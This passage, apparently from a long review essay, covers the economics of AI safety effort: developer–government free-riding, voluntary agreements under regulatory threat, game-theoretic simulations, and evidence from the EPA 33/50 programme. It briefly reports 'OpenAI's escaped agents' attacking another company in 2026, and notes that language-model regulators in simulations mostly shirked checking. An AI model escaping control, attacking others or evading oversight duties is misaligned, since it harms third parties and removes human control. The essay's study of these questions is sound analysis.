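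The same thing happens in the model of the firm and the government when their efforts add together. If the firm had to compensate the government for all its losses from inadequate safety, the government would do nothing and the firm would do 5. Total effort would be the same as before, at twice the cost. If the law required only 3.33 from the firm, the government would reduce its effort to 2.22, for a total of 5.56. That is better than 5 but less than 6.67, because the law binds only one party.

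A legal standard is more useful when both parties' efforts are needed. Varian points out that full liability doesn't generally work in the weakest-link case, but a standard of due care can, partly because it gives the parties an obvious level to coordinate on. The court must know what that level is. Shavell observes that a negligence rule also doesn't cover precautions that courts can't check, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. A court would have similar trouble judging how seriously a developer's staff took a worrying test result.

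Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider accidents that either party could prevent alone, as when two bystanders on opposite banks of a river see someone drowning. The law might sensibly hold liable whichever bystander could have helped at lower cost, but neither may know at the time who that is. Each bystander's effort also reduces the other's chance of being held liable, so both do too little. The article calls this a "tragedy of common safety" and argues that fines for careless conduct work better than damages, because a careless person pays the fine even if no accident happens. It assumes an ideal regulator and sets aside the risk of industry capture.

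### When nobody can tell who did the work

After an AI-assisted attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether the developer's safeguards or the government's evaluation failed. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied this problem among people who work together. It showed that if only their joint output is visible, no way of dividing all of it among them will get everyone to put in the right amount of effort.

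Suppose two partners can each make an effort that costs $60 and adds $100 to their joint income. If they split the income equally, each gets back only $50 of the $100, so neither works, although they would have made a combined profit of $80 if both had. Shirking saves a partner $60, so to keep both working, each partner's share would have to fall by at least $60 whenever one of them shirked. Those losses would total at least $120, but one partner's shirking reduces the income by only $100, and a partnership that shares out all its income can't cut the partners' combined shares by more than the income falls. Border (2004) proves in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* that no way of sharing the full income avoids this problem.

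An outsider can solve the problem by paying each partner $90 if income reaches $200 and nothing otherwise. If one partner works, the other then earns $30 by working and nothing by shirking. The outsider keeps $20 when both partners work but all $100 when only one does, so it may want them to fail. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that such contracts don't generally work when the members dislike risk.

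Developers and governments share the losses from an AI accident much as partners share income, and neither can easily punish both for a bad result. An outside body could punish both, or it could inspect each one's work directly, which would make collective punishment unnecessary.

### What the two-party model leaves out

The model has only one firm. Varian found that when the weakest effort determines a system's reliability, adding more parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care expensive. The effect of delaying AI development also depends partly on the developer that delays least, which was Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause alone. Varian also found that when reliability depends on the sum of efforts, adding identical parties leaves the total effort unchanged, even though more people benefit from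 it.

A large group may also leave the work to one member. Faias and colleagues describe a case where only one of three people contributes to a public good. All three can end up better off if the other two each give that person a dollar, provided the extra contribution is worth more than a dollar to each of them. Developers that do little testing could similarly gain by funding a competent tester, but each would rather the others paid, so somebody would have to collect the money.

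The model also assumes that both parties have the same information, whereas a developer usually knows more about its AI model than officials do. Potters and colleagues (2005) showed that if an informed donor gives first, uninformed donors will copy the decision, which gives the informed donor a reason to contribute when the cause is worthwhile. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards may likewise persuade officials that the danger is real. But if it expects them to respond with an expensive rule, it has a reason to appear unconcerned. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when costs are hidden, even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game, where both parties' efforts are needed, is inefficient.

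The amount of danger is fixed in the model, but protection can encourage people to take more risk. Kousky and colleagues report that when engineers raised a levee in Missouri to withstand a 500-year flood, investment in the land behind it "skyrocketed". Better government testing might similarly encourage developers to release models sooner or give them more freedom to act. Some of the public effort would then produce more AI rather than safer AI, which may still be worthwhile if the AI is useful enough.

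Finally, the government in the model can only contribute, whereas a real one can also give orders. If it could demand any effort from the firm at no cost to itself, it would demand 10 and contribute nothing. The firm would pay 100 for a gain of 50, and the two parties' combined net benefit would be zero, compared with 62.5 when each chose for itself. A real government would stop well before this, since ruining its AI industry would lose it tax revenue and perhaps an election. Still, developers have some reason to fear officials who can order a delay without paying for it, and even the threat of a law requiring one may change what developers do.

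## Economic models of voluntary effort under threat of regulation

A developer may volunteer safety effort because it fears that a law would cost it more. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published the standard model of this, for pollution, in 1998. A regulator offers not to seek a law if a firm cleans up by an agreed amount. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass one. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, their 1997 companion paper, found that with a single firm, some agreement always leaves both the firm and the regulator better off, and that the firm generally cleans up more when a law is more likely.

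### What the firm will accept

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would require 4 units of safety effort and cost the firm 20. Voluntary effort of x costs x², so 16 of the 20 pays for the effort itself and the other 4 is overhead, such as paperwork and inspections. If the chance of a law is p, a firm that refuses to volunteer expects to pay 20p. It will therefore accept any effort for which

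x² ≤ 20p

At an 80 per cent chance of a law, the firm accepts up to 4 units of effort. At 20 per cent it accepts up to 2, and at 5 per cent up to 1. When the chance falls from 80 to 5 per cent, a sixteenth of its original level, the effort falls only to a quarter, because the first units cost less than later ones. A faint threat might therefore get a developer to run a few extra tests, but not to postpone a launch.

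*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) counts as effort only what a firm does beyond the precautions that pay for themselves, since it would take those anyway. Most of what a developer does to protect its model weights would therefore not count.

Even if the law were certain, the firm would volunteer and would accept up to 4.47 units, more than the law requires, to escape the overhead. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides that follows Charles Kolstad's textbook, similarly argues that an agreement can be better for society than even a perfectly reliable legislature, because a firm that can choose its own methods cleans up more cheaply.

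### What the government will settle for

The government also has a minimum voluntary offer it will accept. Suppose it values effort at 5 per unit and must spend 2 on drafting a law, gathering evidence and persuading legislators. A law would bring it 20, so attempting one is worth 20p − 2, where p is the chance of success. It will accept a voluntary offer of x units only if 5x is at least that much, so x must be at least 4p − 0.4. The minimum is 2.8 units at an 80 per cent chance and 0.4 at 20 per cent.

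Both sides prefer any effort between the least the government will accept and the most the firm will agree to over a fight over legislation, and bargaining power decides where in that range they settle. The firm offers the minimum if it can make the final offer, and the government demands the maximum if it can. For cases in between, Fleckinger and Glachant use the standard Nash bargaining solution, which for equally strong parties picks the effort that maximizes the product of their gains.

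| Chance of a law | Least the government accepts | Equal bargaining power | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2 |

Even the worst negotiator gets more voluntary effort with an 80 per cent threat of regulation than the best negotiator gets with a 20 per cent threat. When the difference in threat is smaller, skill can matter more. A president who wants a signing ceremony by the end of the month is probably not in a strong bargaining position, whatever Congress might do.

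More effort isn't always better. If effort really is worth 5 per unit to the public, the best level for everyone together is 2.5, where another unit would cost the firm as much as the public gains. Because the government in this example ignores the firm's costs, even its minimum is above 2.5 when the chance of a law is 80 per cent, while at 20 per cent the firm's maximum is below 2.5. The best level lies between the two limits only if the chance of a law is between about 31 and 72 per cent.

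### How reliance on promises weakens the threat

So far the chance of a law has been fixed, but a government can change it by what it says and does. Suppose the two sides agree on 3.4 units when the chance of a law is 80 per cent. Officials then praise the agreement, tell legislators that the problem is under control and move the bill's drafters to other work. If the chance of a law drops to 20 per cent, the firm will accept no more than 2 units when the agreement comes up for renewal, and the government would do as well by accepting 0.4 units as by trying to legislate.

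The threat disappears if an attempt to regulate has less than a 10 per cent chance of success. At 5 per cent, an attempt would bring the government 1 on average and cost it 2, so it would not try. A firm that knows this has no reason to offer the single unit it would have agreed to under a credible 5 per cent threat.

A firm that cuts its effort because it no longer fears regulation is not free-riding on the government, since it does not expect the government to do the work. The government may be free-riding on the firm, however, if it gave up on the law because the firm's promises seemed to make it unnecessary. Two-way deferral can therefore begin with one party's free-riding and leave both doing little.

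One remedy is to make the threat easier to carry out. If officials had a finished bill ready and could attempt a law at no cost, their minimum would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 at an 80 per cent chance and from 0.4 to 0.8 at 20 per cent. Even the 5 per cent threat would have some effect. The frontier AI bills already before Congress may strengthen the threat in this way, whether or not they pass.

### Self-regulation that heads off a law

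Without waiting for an offer, a firm can do enough voluntarily that nobody campaigns for a law. Economists call this preemption, which is different from a national law overriding state laws. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers must pay to organise politically, and firms restrain themselves just enough that organising isn't worthwhile. The firms keep consumers out of politics by making them more satisfied with staying out, whereas a company usually keeps a rival out of a market by making entry less rewarding.

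Voluntary effort that prevents a law can be good for everyone. In the running example, with an 80 per cent chance that an attempt at a law succeeds, suppose the firm has already made 3.5 units of effort. A law would add half a unit, worth 2.5 to the government, so an attempt would bring 2 on average and cost 2, and the government would gain nothing by trying. The firm's effort is worth 17.5 to the government, compared with 14 for an attempt at a law with no voluntary effort in place. The firm has spent 12.25 to avoid an expected cost of 16. It has to do more than the 2.8 units it might have negotiated, because the government keeps the 3.5 units even if its attempt at a law fails.

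The argument depends on people knowing what the firm has done. If a press release alone persuades them not to campaign for a law, the firm avoids the law without having done enough to justify that. This is a serious worry with AI, where outside auditors mostly have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

A stronger threat can also lead to less self-regulation. Several of the scholars cited by Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, argue that voluntary approaches work best under a strong threat, but Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found exceptions. In the running example, when the chance of a law is 15 per cent, the firm can prevent it with 1.33 units of effort, which cost 1.78, less than the expected cost of 3 from the law. At 40 per cent it would need 3 units, which cost 9 against an expected 8, so it does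 nothing and hopes the law fails. At 80 per cent it volunteers again. An agreement would avoid the lapse at 40 per cent, since any effort from 1.2 to 2.8 units would then be acceptable to both sides.

Lyon and Maxwell also considered firms that do not know how easily their opponents could mount a campaign. Such a firm may do extra voluntary work in case the opponents turn out to be well organised. This might explain why American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 while the Bush administration rejected compulsory limits. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers under President Trump, because they have to consider the next Congress as well as the current one.

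Fleckinger and Glachant study what happens when a firm can regulate itself first and the government can still negotiate afterwards. In their model, the government chooses how hard to push for a law, and it pushes less if the firm has already done part of the work. As a numerical example, suppose the government can pass a law with probability p at a cost of 12.5p², instead of the flat cost of 2.

| | Firm does nothing first | Firm first does 2 units |
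|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law the government pays for | 80% | 40% |
| Government's expected gain if it legislates | 8 | 12 |
| Most the firm accepts if they negotiate | 4 | 3.2 |

If the government intends to legislate, the firm's early effort helps the public, which keeps those 2 units even if the bill fails. If the government intends to negotiate and is good at it, the early effort hurts the public because it weakens the threat behind the negotiation. Voluntary work that looks generous may partly be a way to get a milder agreement.

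If the government negotiates badly, the firm will offer it no more than the 8 it could have had by legislating, and has no reason to do anything beforehand. If the government could refuse to negotiate, the firm would voluntarily do about 2 units to soften the coming law, and the government would get 12. Fleckinger and Glachant find that a ban on voluntary agreements would therefore help a weak government and harm a strong one. This still holds when they let the firm lobby, but not when the government can influence only how strict the law is, in which case self-regulation makes no difference to welfare.

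### One threat shared by several firms

Congress would regulate all frontier developers together, so each benefits if the others do enough to prevent regulation. Dawson and Segerson's working paper *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003, published in a journal in 2008) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and makes a profit of $100, and cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x² dollars. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't do this voluntarily, it will tax emissions at $4 a unit, which would leave each firm with a profit of $64.

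If both firms cut by 2, each keeps $96. But if one firm is going to cut anyway, the other does better to free-ride, cutting nothing and keeping $100. To meet the industry target, the first firm then has to cut by 4, which leaves it with $84. It will do so because $84 is better than $64.

The loss here is the extra cost, since one firm spends $16 to cut by 4, whereas two firms cutting by 2 each would have spent $8 in total. Dawson and Segerson find that in a larger industry, the smallest group of firms that can profitably meet the target does so, and the rest do nothing. Each member stays because the group would collapse without it. With a tougher target of 12 units, there is also an equilibrium in which no firm acts and the government imposes the tax.

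This fairly optimistic account of free-riding depends on a fixed, measurable target and a guaranteed penalty for missing it, and AI developers face neither. Congress has not said how much safety effort would be enough to keep it from legislating, so no company can be sure that its own contribution makes the difference. Each therefore has a reason to do a little less, and total effort falls as well as being badly distributed. Segerson and Miceli warned that free-riding among several firms can make an agreement less likely.

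*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar problem among frontier developers. A disaster at one company could bring a crackdown on all of them, yet purely self-interested companies would each leave the cost of preventing it to the others. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the September 2026 accord, but they will benefit along with the signatories if the accord keeps Congress from acting. They are not necessarily free-riders, since they may be doing as much as the signatories.

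### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Most voluntary agreements have no legal force, so if a firm breaks one, the government's only punishment is to seek the law it had given up. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that this punishment comes late, and that a firm may sign an agreement simply to postpone the law, with no intention of keeping it.

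Suppose a law would come three years after the firm breaks its promise, and the firm values each year's money at four-fifths of the previous year's. A cost three years away then counts for about half as much as the same cost today. Under an 80 per cent threat, the most the firm will deliver falls from 4 units to 2.9, just above the government's minimum of 2.8. If the firm values each year's money at seven-tenths of the previous year's, it will deliver at most 2.3. That is below the minimum, so no agreement that satisfies the government will hold, even though the firm would still be happy to sign one.

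*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) found that such agreements can be better than legislation when lobbying strongly influences Congress and neither side discounts the future heavily. Lobbying matters because it can weaken the law that would otherwise be passed. The first condition may well hold for AI, given what the industry spends on politics. The second probably doesn't, because a developer that gains three years, which is several generations of models, may care little about what happens afterwards.

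### The US threat and company effort, 2023 to 2026

If developers respond to the threat of regulation, their effort should rise and fall with it. Nobody has measured how likely developers thought a law was, so the table below uses public events as a proxy for the threat.

| Period | US regulatory threat | Company effort | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–October 2023 | Up: the White House promises binding rules, then orders companies to report on large training runs | Up: 15 companies make safety promises; Anthropic publishes a safety framework | Yes |
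| August–September 2024 | Up, then down: California's legislature passes SB 1047 and the governor vetoes it | Up: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to government testing | Unclear |
| January–April 2025 | Down: Trump revokes Biden's order | Mixed: four companies publish frameworks; Google releases a model without its safety report; OpenAI reserves the right to adjust to rivals | Partly |
| July 2025–February 2026 | Mixed: the Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws and California passes one; Trump then orders a campaign against such laws | Mixed: companies expand their frameworks; Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Unclear |
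| June–July 2026 | Up: the government takes Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days | Up: OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Yes |
| August–September 2026 | Low: Trump favours self-policing and the House Speaker promises no legislation | Up: OpenAI pauses training twice; six companies sign the accord | No |
| November 2026 | Up: Democrats win both houses of Congress | Up: Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Yes |

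The threat of regulation and companies' voluntary effort match in three of the four periods where both are clear. This mildly favours the threat model over the idea that companies do more when the government does less. But if each match were a coin toss, there would be at least three matches in four almost a third of the time, and dividing the periods differently might change the count.

The timing of some of the effort also doesn't fit the models. The four frameworks of early 2025 appeared just after the threat of US regulation had fallen, because the companies had agreed to a deadline in Seoul nine months earlier. Europe was also introducing rules for the same companies, which gave them a reason to write frameworks regardless of what happened in Washington.

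Shared shocks are a bigger problem because they can make the threat of regulation and voluntary effort rise together when neither has caused the other. The rapid progress of chatbots in early 2023 worried both officials and developers, and both would probably have acted even if neither had been watching the other. In 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents gave politicians a reason to talk about regulation and OpenAI a reason to stop training.

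Companies may slow down even without the threat of a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. The pauses of August and September 2026 could be an early case of such restraint, though OpenAI was also dealing with its own accidents.

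Competition could explain the retreats equally well. Rost blames competitive pressure for the erosion of voluntary commitments, but also notes that the revocation of federal requirements in January 2025 reduced outside constraint on all of them. The two happened together, and the public record does not show how much each contributed to the retreats.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes when political opposition rules out stronger measures. The 2026 accord fits that description well, since Trump's opposition to regulation preceded it.

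Even a much longer table would be hard to interpret, because the theory allows for both results. A greater threat usually raises effort, but effort that prevents a law also lowers the threat, and in Lyon and Maxwell's model a moderate threat can produce less effort than a weak one. A better test would compare firms that faced different threats at the same time, but this would be hard to do with the largest American developers, since any federal law would probably cover them all.

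## Simulations of developers, regulators and users

A simulation can rerun events with a larger fine or cheaper inspections and leave everything else unchanged, which is impossible with the real AI industry. Most simulations of AI safety use evolutionary game theory, in which actors don't need to reason well or predict what others will do. Each actor follows a strategy, such as always taking precautions, and earns payoffs from its encounters with others. From time to time, an actor compares its payoff with another's, and the more the other earns by comparison, the more likely the actor is to copy its strategy. In a typical setting, an actor has a 73 per cent chance of copying one that earns 10 points more. Actors also occasionally switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

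A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome given certain payoffs, but not how large the effect would be in reality, because the researchers choose the payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that there have been few attempts to quantify what AI regulation would do.

### Safe and unsafe developers in a race

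In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated developers racing in pairs for a large prize, such as market dominance. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe developers pay nothing and work faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but they risk a disaster that wipes out all their earnings. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's choice from the previous round.

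The prize is 10,000 points and takes a safe developer 100 rounds to win, so two safe developers who finish together earn about 50 points each per round. (Their other income is too small to matter here.) If unsafe work carries a 60 per cent risk of disaster, the expected earnings per round are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 60 | 30 |

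A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers earn 30 each, while two safe ones would earn 50 each. If unsafe work is s times as fast, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent in this example. But safe strategies are more likely than unsafe ones to take over only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone. With five developers, its upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

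The dilemma zone contains two different problems. When the risk is above 67 per cent, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns less than the 50 it would earn by being safe too. It cuts corners only because it fears that its rival will, so reassurance would solve the problem. Below 67 per cent, reassurance would not help, because a developer earns more by being unsafe even if it is sure that its rival will be safe.

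The simulation results support compulsory safety only in the dilemma zone and only when the prize is close. When the prize is a million rounds away, speed hardly matters and safe strategies spread more easily. In some of these cases developers would have earned more by taking risks, and the study recommends encouraging them to take risks in those cases.

That recommendation depends on whose losses count. "Social welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff, and even the version with shared disasters spreads the damage only among developers. If the public lost as much in each disaster as the developer did, developers and the public combined would be better off with two safe developers at any risk above 17 per cent, rather than above 33 per cent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* partly defends the omission by arguing that many of the most severe risks may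 fall first on AI's own developers and immediate users. This may be true of a model that damages its developer's computers, but not of one that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, or of OpenAI's escaped agents, which attacked another company.

### Commitments and the punishment of cheats

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers in this race agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that breaks it can lose speed as a punishment, imposed either by its rival or by an outside institution, while one that refuses to sign faces no penalty. With punishment by rivals, there are five strategies:

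| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct | Most common when disaster risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe | Low |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe with another signer, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats | Intermediate |
| Safe non-signer | No | Always safe | High |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | Safe with another signer, otherwise unsafe | Never |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe | Never, but can survive if punishment is inefficient |

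The agreement works because signers act safely only towards rivals that have also signed. At a 60 per cent risk of disaster, two honest signers earn about 50 each. A developer that refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and earns 30, so it gains nothing by refusing. A signer that cheated would earn 60, so punishment is needed to prevent cheating.

Efficient punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins the race. If punishing slows the punisher by as much as it slows the cheat, the punisher stops and cheats can survive. A signer who doesn't punish avoids this loss of speed and free-rides on the signers who do. An outside institution is not in the race, so punishing doesn't slow it, but its penalty must still be large enough, since halving it gave weaker results in the dilemma zone.

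Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had made a promise. Punishing all unsafe work efficiently also suppressed risk-taking below the 33 per cent threshold, where developers would have gained from it. The study's title refers to this as "over-regulation", a description that again leaves out the public's losses.

The commitments in this model are voluntary only in that nobody has to sign them. The White House promises of 2023 and 2026 have no penalties, so they most resemble the case in which cheats survive. The simulation gives more support to the clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that let them respond to less careful rivals. Such clauses can discourage a rival from refusing to cooperate if it would prefer both companies to be safe, but they do not help against a rival that would rather race.

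### Regulators that may not check

Regulators can shirk too. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) simulated populations of users, developers and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to check. The regulators could be public agencies or private auditors, and other simulations let private ones compete. In the main examples, a developer gains 4 when a user adopts its AI, precautions cost it 0.5, and it is fined 1.5 if a regulator catches it without them. The regulator also receives 4 when users adopt AI, as if its funding came from a tax on sales. Checking costs the regulator 0.5 in one set of runs and 5 in the other.

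In the basic version, the regulator receives its payment of 4 whether or not it checks, so checking only costs it money. Regulators stop checking, and developers stop taking precautions. Larger fines make no difference because nobody imposes them. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them, and reject AI altogether if it does them more harm than good. Both outcomes are stable, and neither involves any safety effort by regulators or developers.

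The regulator here would shirk whether or not developers were safe, because nobody rewards it for checking. It is therefore not free-riding on them, even though the two sides appear to be deferring to each other.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first pays regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the reward, after the cost of imposing the fine, is 1.5, and all users adopt AI. Regulators then gain from checking only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from taking precautions only while more than a third of regulators check. This can produce an endless cycle in which regulators start checking, developers become safe, regulators catch too few offenders and stop checking, and developers become unsafe again.

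The second remedy is users who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that shirks then loses the payoff of 4 it would have received from each of these users. When all developers are safe and checking costs 0.5, checking is worthwhile if more than an eighth of users do this. In the simulation, a low checking cost and users of this kind together led to safe AI and widespread adoption, even when unsafe AI would have harmed users.

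When checking costs 5, the remedy fails because the regulator would spend 5 to protect an income of 4. A reward for catching offenders can restart some checking, but the reward disappears once developers are safe. The simulation therefore supports the study's recommendation that governments make checking cheaper, for instance by building up their own testing staff. It can't be used to judge whether checking frontier models is already cheap enough, because the researchers chose both the 4 and the 5.

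The remedy also requires the regulator's income to depend on users' trust. Congress funds CAISI, the US testing body, so CAISI loses no money when a user who distrusts its work stops using a chatbot. Legislators would instead have to base its funding on the quality of its tests, which they would need some way to judge.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) studied users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can check its work at a cost. They defined trust as checking less often. Some users, for example, check every time until they have seen enough safe behaviour, then check only occasionally. An unsafe developer can exploit users in every round if they never check, but it makes only one sale to a user who always checks.

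The simulations had three long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or users widely adopt safe AI. Bashir and colleagues found that users widely adopt safe AI only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety and checking costs users little enough that they do it at least occasionally. But the penalty is built into this model, so the regulator can't shirk as it can in the three-population model.

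### Journalists as soft regulators

Bad publicity might partly substitute for regulation where there is no effective regulator. In 2024, for example, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts forbade departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who could follow a good news outlet, follow a bad one, adopt every AI product, or adopt none. In the standard setting, the good outlet identified unsafe developers correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the bad one did no better than chance. Following the good outlet reduced the user's payoff by 0.1, and following the bad one was free.

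A developer earned 0.4 from each user who adopted its product. If every user followed the good outlet, a safe developer would earn 0.36 on average and an unsafe one 0.04, so precautions would be worthwhile if they cost less than 0.32. In the simulation, cooperation broke down once precautions cost about 0.25, presumably because some users did not follow the good outlet. Cooperation also broke down when the news became too expensive or too inaccurate.

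Even when the outlet kept developers safe, it tended to lose readers as a result. Once most products were safe, users could save money by adopting everything without reading the news. Unsafe developers then returned, and the news became worth paying for again.

The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. In one example, the cycle continued if half the developers were safe at first, but if only 45 per cent were, all developers became unsafe and users stopped using AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried almost 1.2 million starting mixes in their standard setting, and 38.6 per cent ended in this collapse. That figure is not the chance of a real collapse, because the real industry did not start from a randomly chosen mix. The collapse was less permanent in simulations of 100 users and 50 developers, where random changes of strategy could restore cooperation.

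*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) puts regulators back into the model. When journalists reported accurately on developers, developers became safer and regulators stopped checking them, because the journalists were already doing the checking. This is close to free-riding by the regulators, although users were no worse off while the reporting stayed accurate. When journalists reported on regulators instead, regulators had to keep checking developers to retain users' trust. If journalists gained little from being right and lost little from being wrong, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

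These models of media and trust cover only harm to the person using the AI. A programmer who reads that a coding assistant could help terrorists may keep paying for it because it still works well. Consumer pressure is therefore likely to work better against unreliable medical advice than against the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the copying rule with language models, which read a description of the game and choose what to do. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the user, developer and regulator in the game by Alalawi and colleagues. Each run used one model for all three roles, and the players did not communicate.

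In single-round games, letting users judge the regulator by its reputation had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's players became more trusting and cooperative, while Mistral Large's users rejected AI, its developers made AI unsafe and its regulators shirked. When the game lasted ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's became less cooperative at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues concluded that the choice of model profoundly affects the results. They hypothesized that the models mix the stated payoffs with attitudes from their training data.

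The language models' behavior also differed from the equations' predictions in the media game. Balabanova and colleagues found that the language-model regulators mostly shirked even when journalists were investigating them.

A model may choose the unsafe option because it misunderstood the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven language models on an AI race with two to five players, and checked their understanding before interpreting their choices. Models could recall the rules well but still be poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, without changing the rules, could change what they did next.

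A simulation's prompts can also build in part of its result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses language models to play AI companies, funders and a regulator, and its prompts give the companies reputations. One company, Apex AI, has a "safety-research thesis" and aims to show that a safety-first laboratory can succeed commercially. If Apex AI spends heavily on safety, this is weak evidence about what a real company would do under the same incentives.

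Human players are better evidence, though they don't run AI companies either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best behavioural predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the player's opponent had just made one. A player's position in the race also mattered. These findings came from exploratory analyses and need repeating, but they support including developers that copy their rivals in the race model. They also suggest that a single careless company could lower safety effort across the industry, even if no company expected the government to do the safety work.

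## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Economists have spent almost thirty years measuring what firms do after they join a voluntary programme. Much of the evidence comes from studies of chemical pollution in the United States, where factories have had to report their toxic emissions to a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory, since 1987. Researchers can therefore compare a firm's promises with its reported emissions, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for an AI developer.

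### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Suppose the firms in a programme cut their pollution by 30 per cent while other firms cut theirs by 10. The programme may have worked, or it may have attracted careful firms that were going to make the cuts anyway. Economists call this problem selection bias. It can also make a useful programme look ineffective, if heavy polluters join to improve their image.

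*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) compared 165 members of 33/50, a US government programme to reduce toxic emissions, with 160 firms that were invited but did not join. The average member emitted nearly eight times as much of the targeted chemicals, weighted by toxicity, as the average non-member, and employed seven times as many people. Government inspectors had visited the average member 13 times in the previous two years, and the average non-member fewer than three times.

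Researchers can adjust for differences between members and non-members that they can measure, such as size, but hidden differences, such as how much managers care about pollution, are harder to deal with. A simple approach compares how much each group changed after the programme began. If members cut emissions by 30 per cent and non-members by 20 per cent, the estimated effect of the programme is a cut of 10 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

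Researchers can also predict from each firm's known characteristics whether it would join the programme. A firm that joins when it was predicted not to probably has some hidden reason, and researchers can estimate whether firms with such reasons also tend to pollute less.

A third approach is to find something that pushes some firms into the programme but has no other effect on the outcome. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Suppose a federal rule makes joining cheaper for one group of firms, so that 60 per cent of them join, compared with 20 per cent of other firms. If pollution then falls by 4 points more in the first group, the extra 40 per cent of firms that joined must account for the whole difference, so joining reduced pollution by 4/0.4, or 10 points. Researchers can argue that the rule had no other effect on pollution, but they can't prove it.

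### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It aimed to cut national emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 accepted. Members filed plans to reduce their emissions but faced no penalty if they failed to carry them out.

Emissions of the 17 chemicals fell by more than 52 per cent between 1990 and 1996, about twice as fast as emissions of other reported chemicals. The EPA cited these figures as signs of success. But non-members cut their emissions by 42.9 per cent over the same period, compared with 59.3 per cent for members. By simple subtraction, about 16 points could be attributed to the programme, little more than a quarter of the members' reduction. The 1988 baseline also made the targets easier to meet. In Innes and Sam's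 sample, non-members had cut their emissions by 35.5 per cent by 1990, so as a group they had passed the first target before the programme existed.

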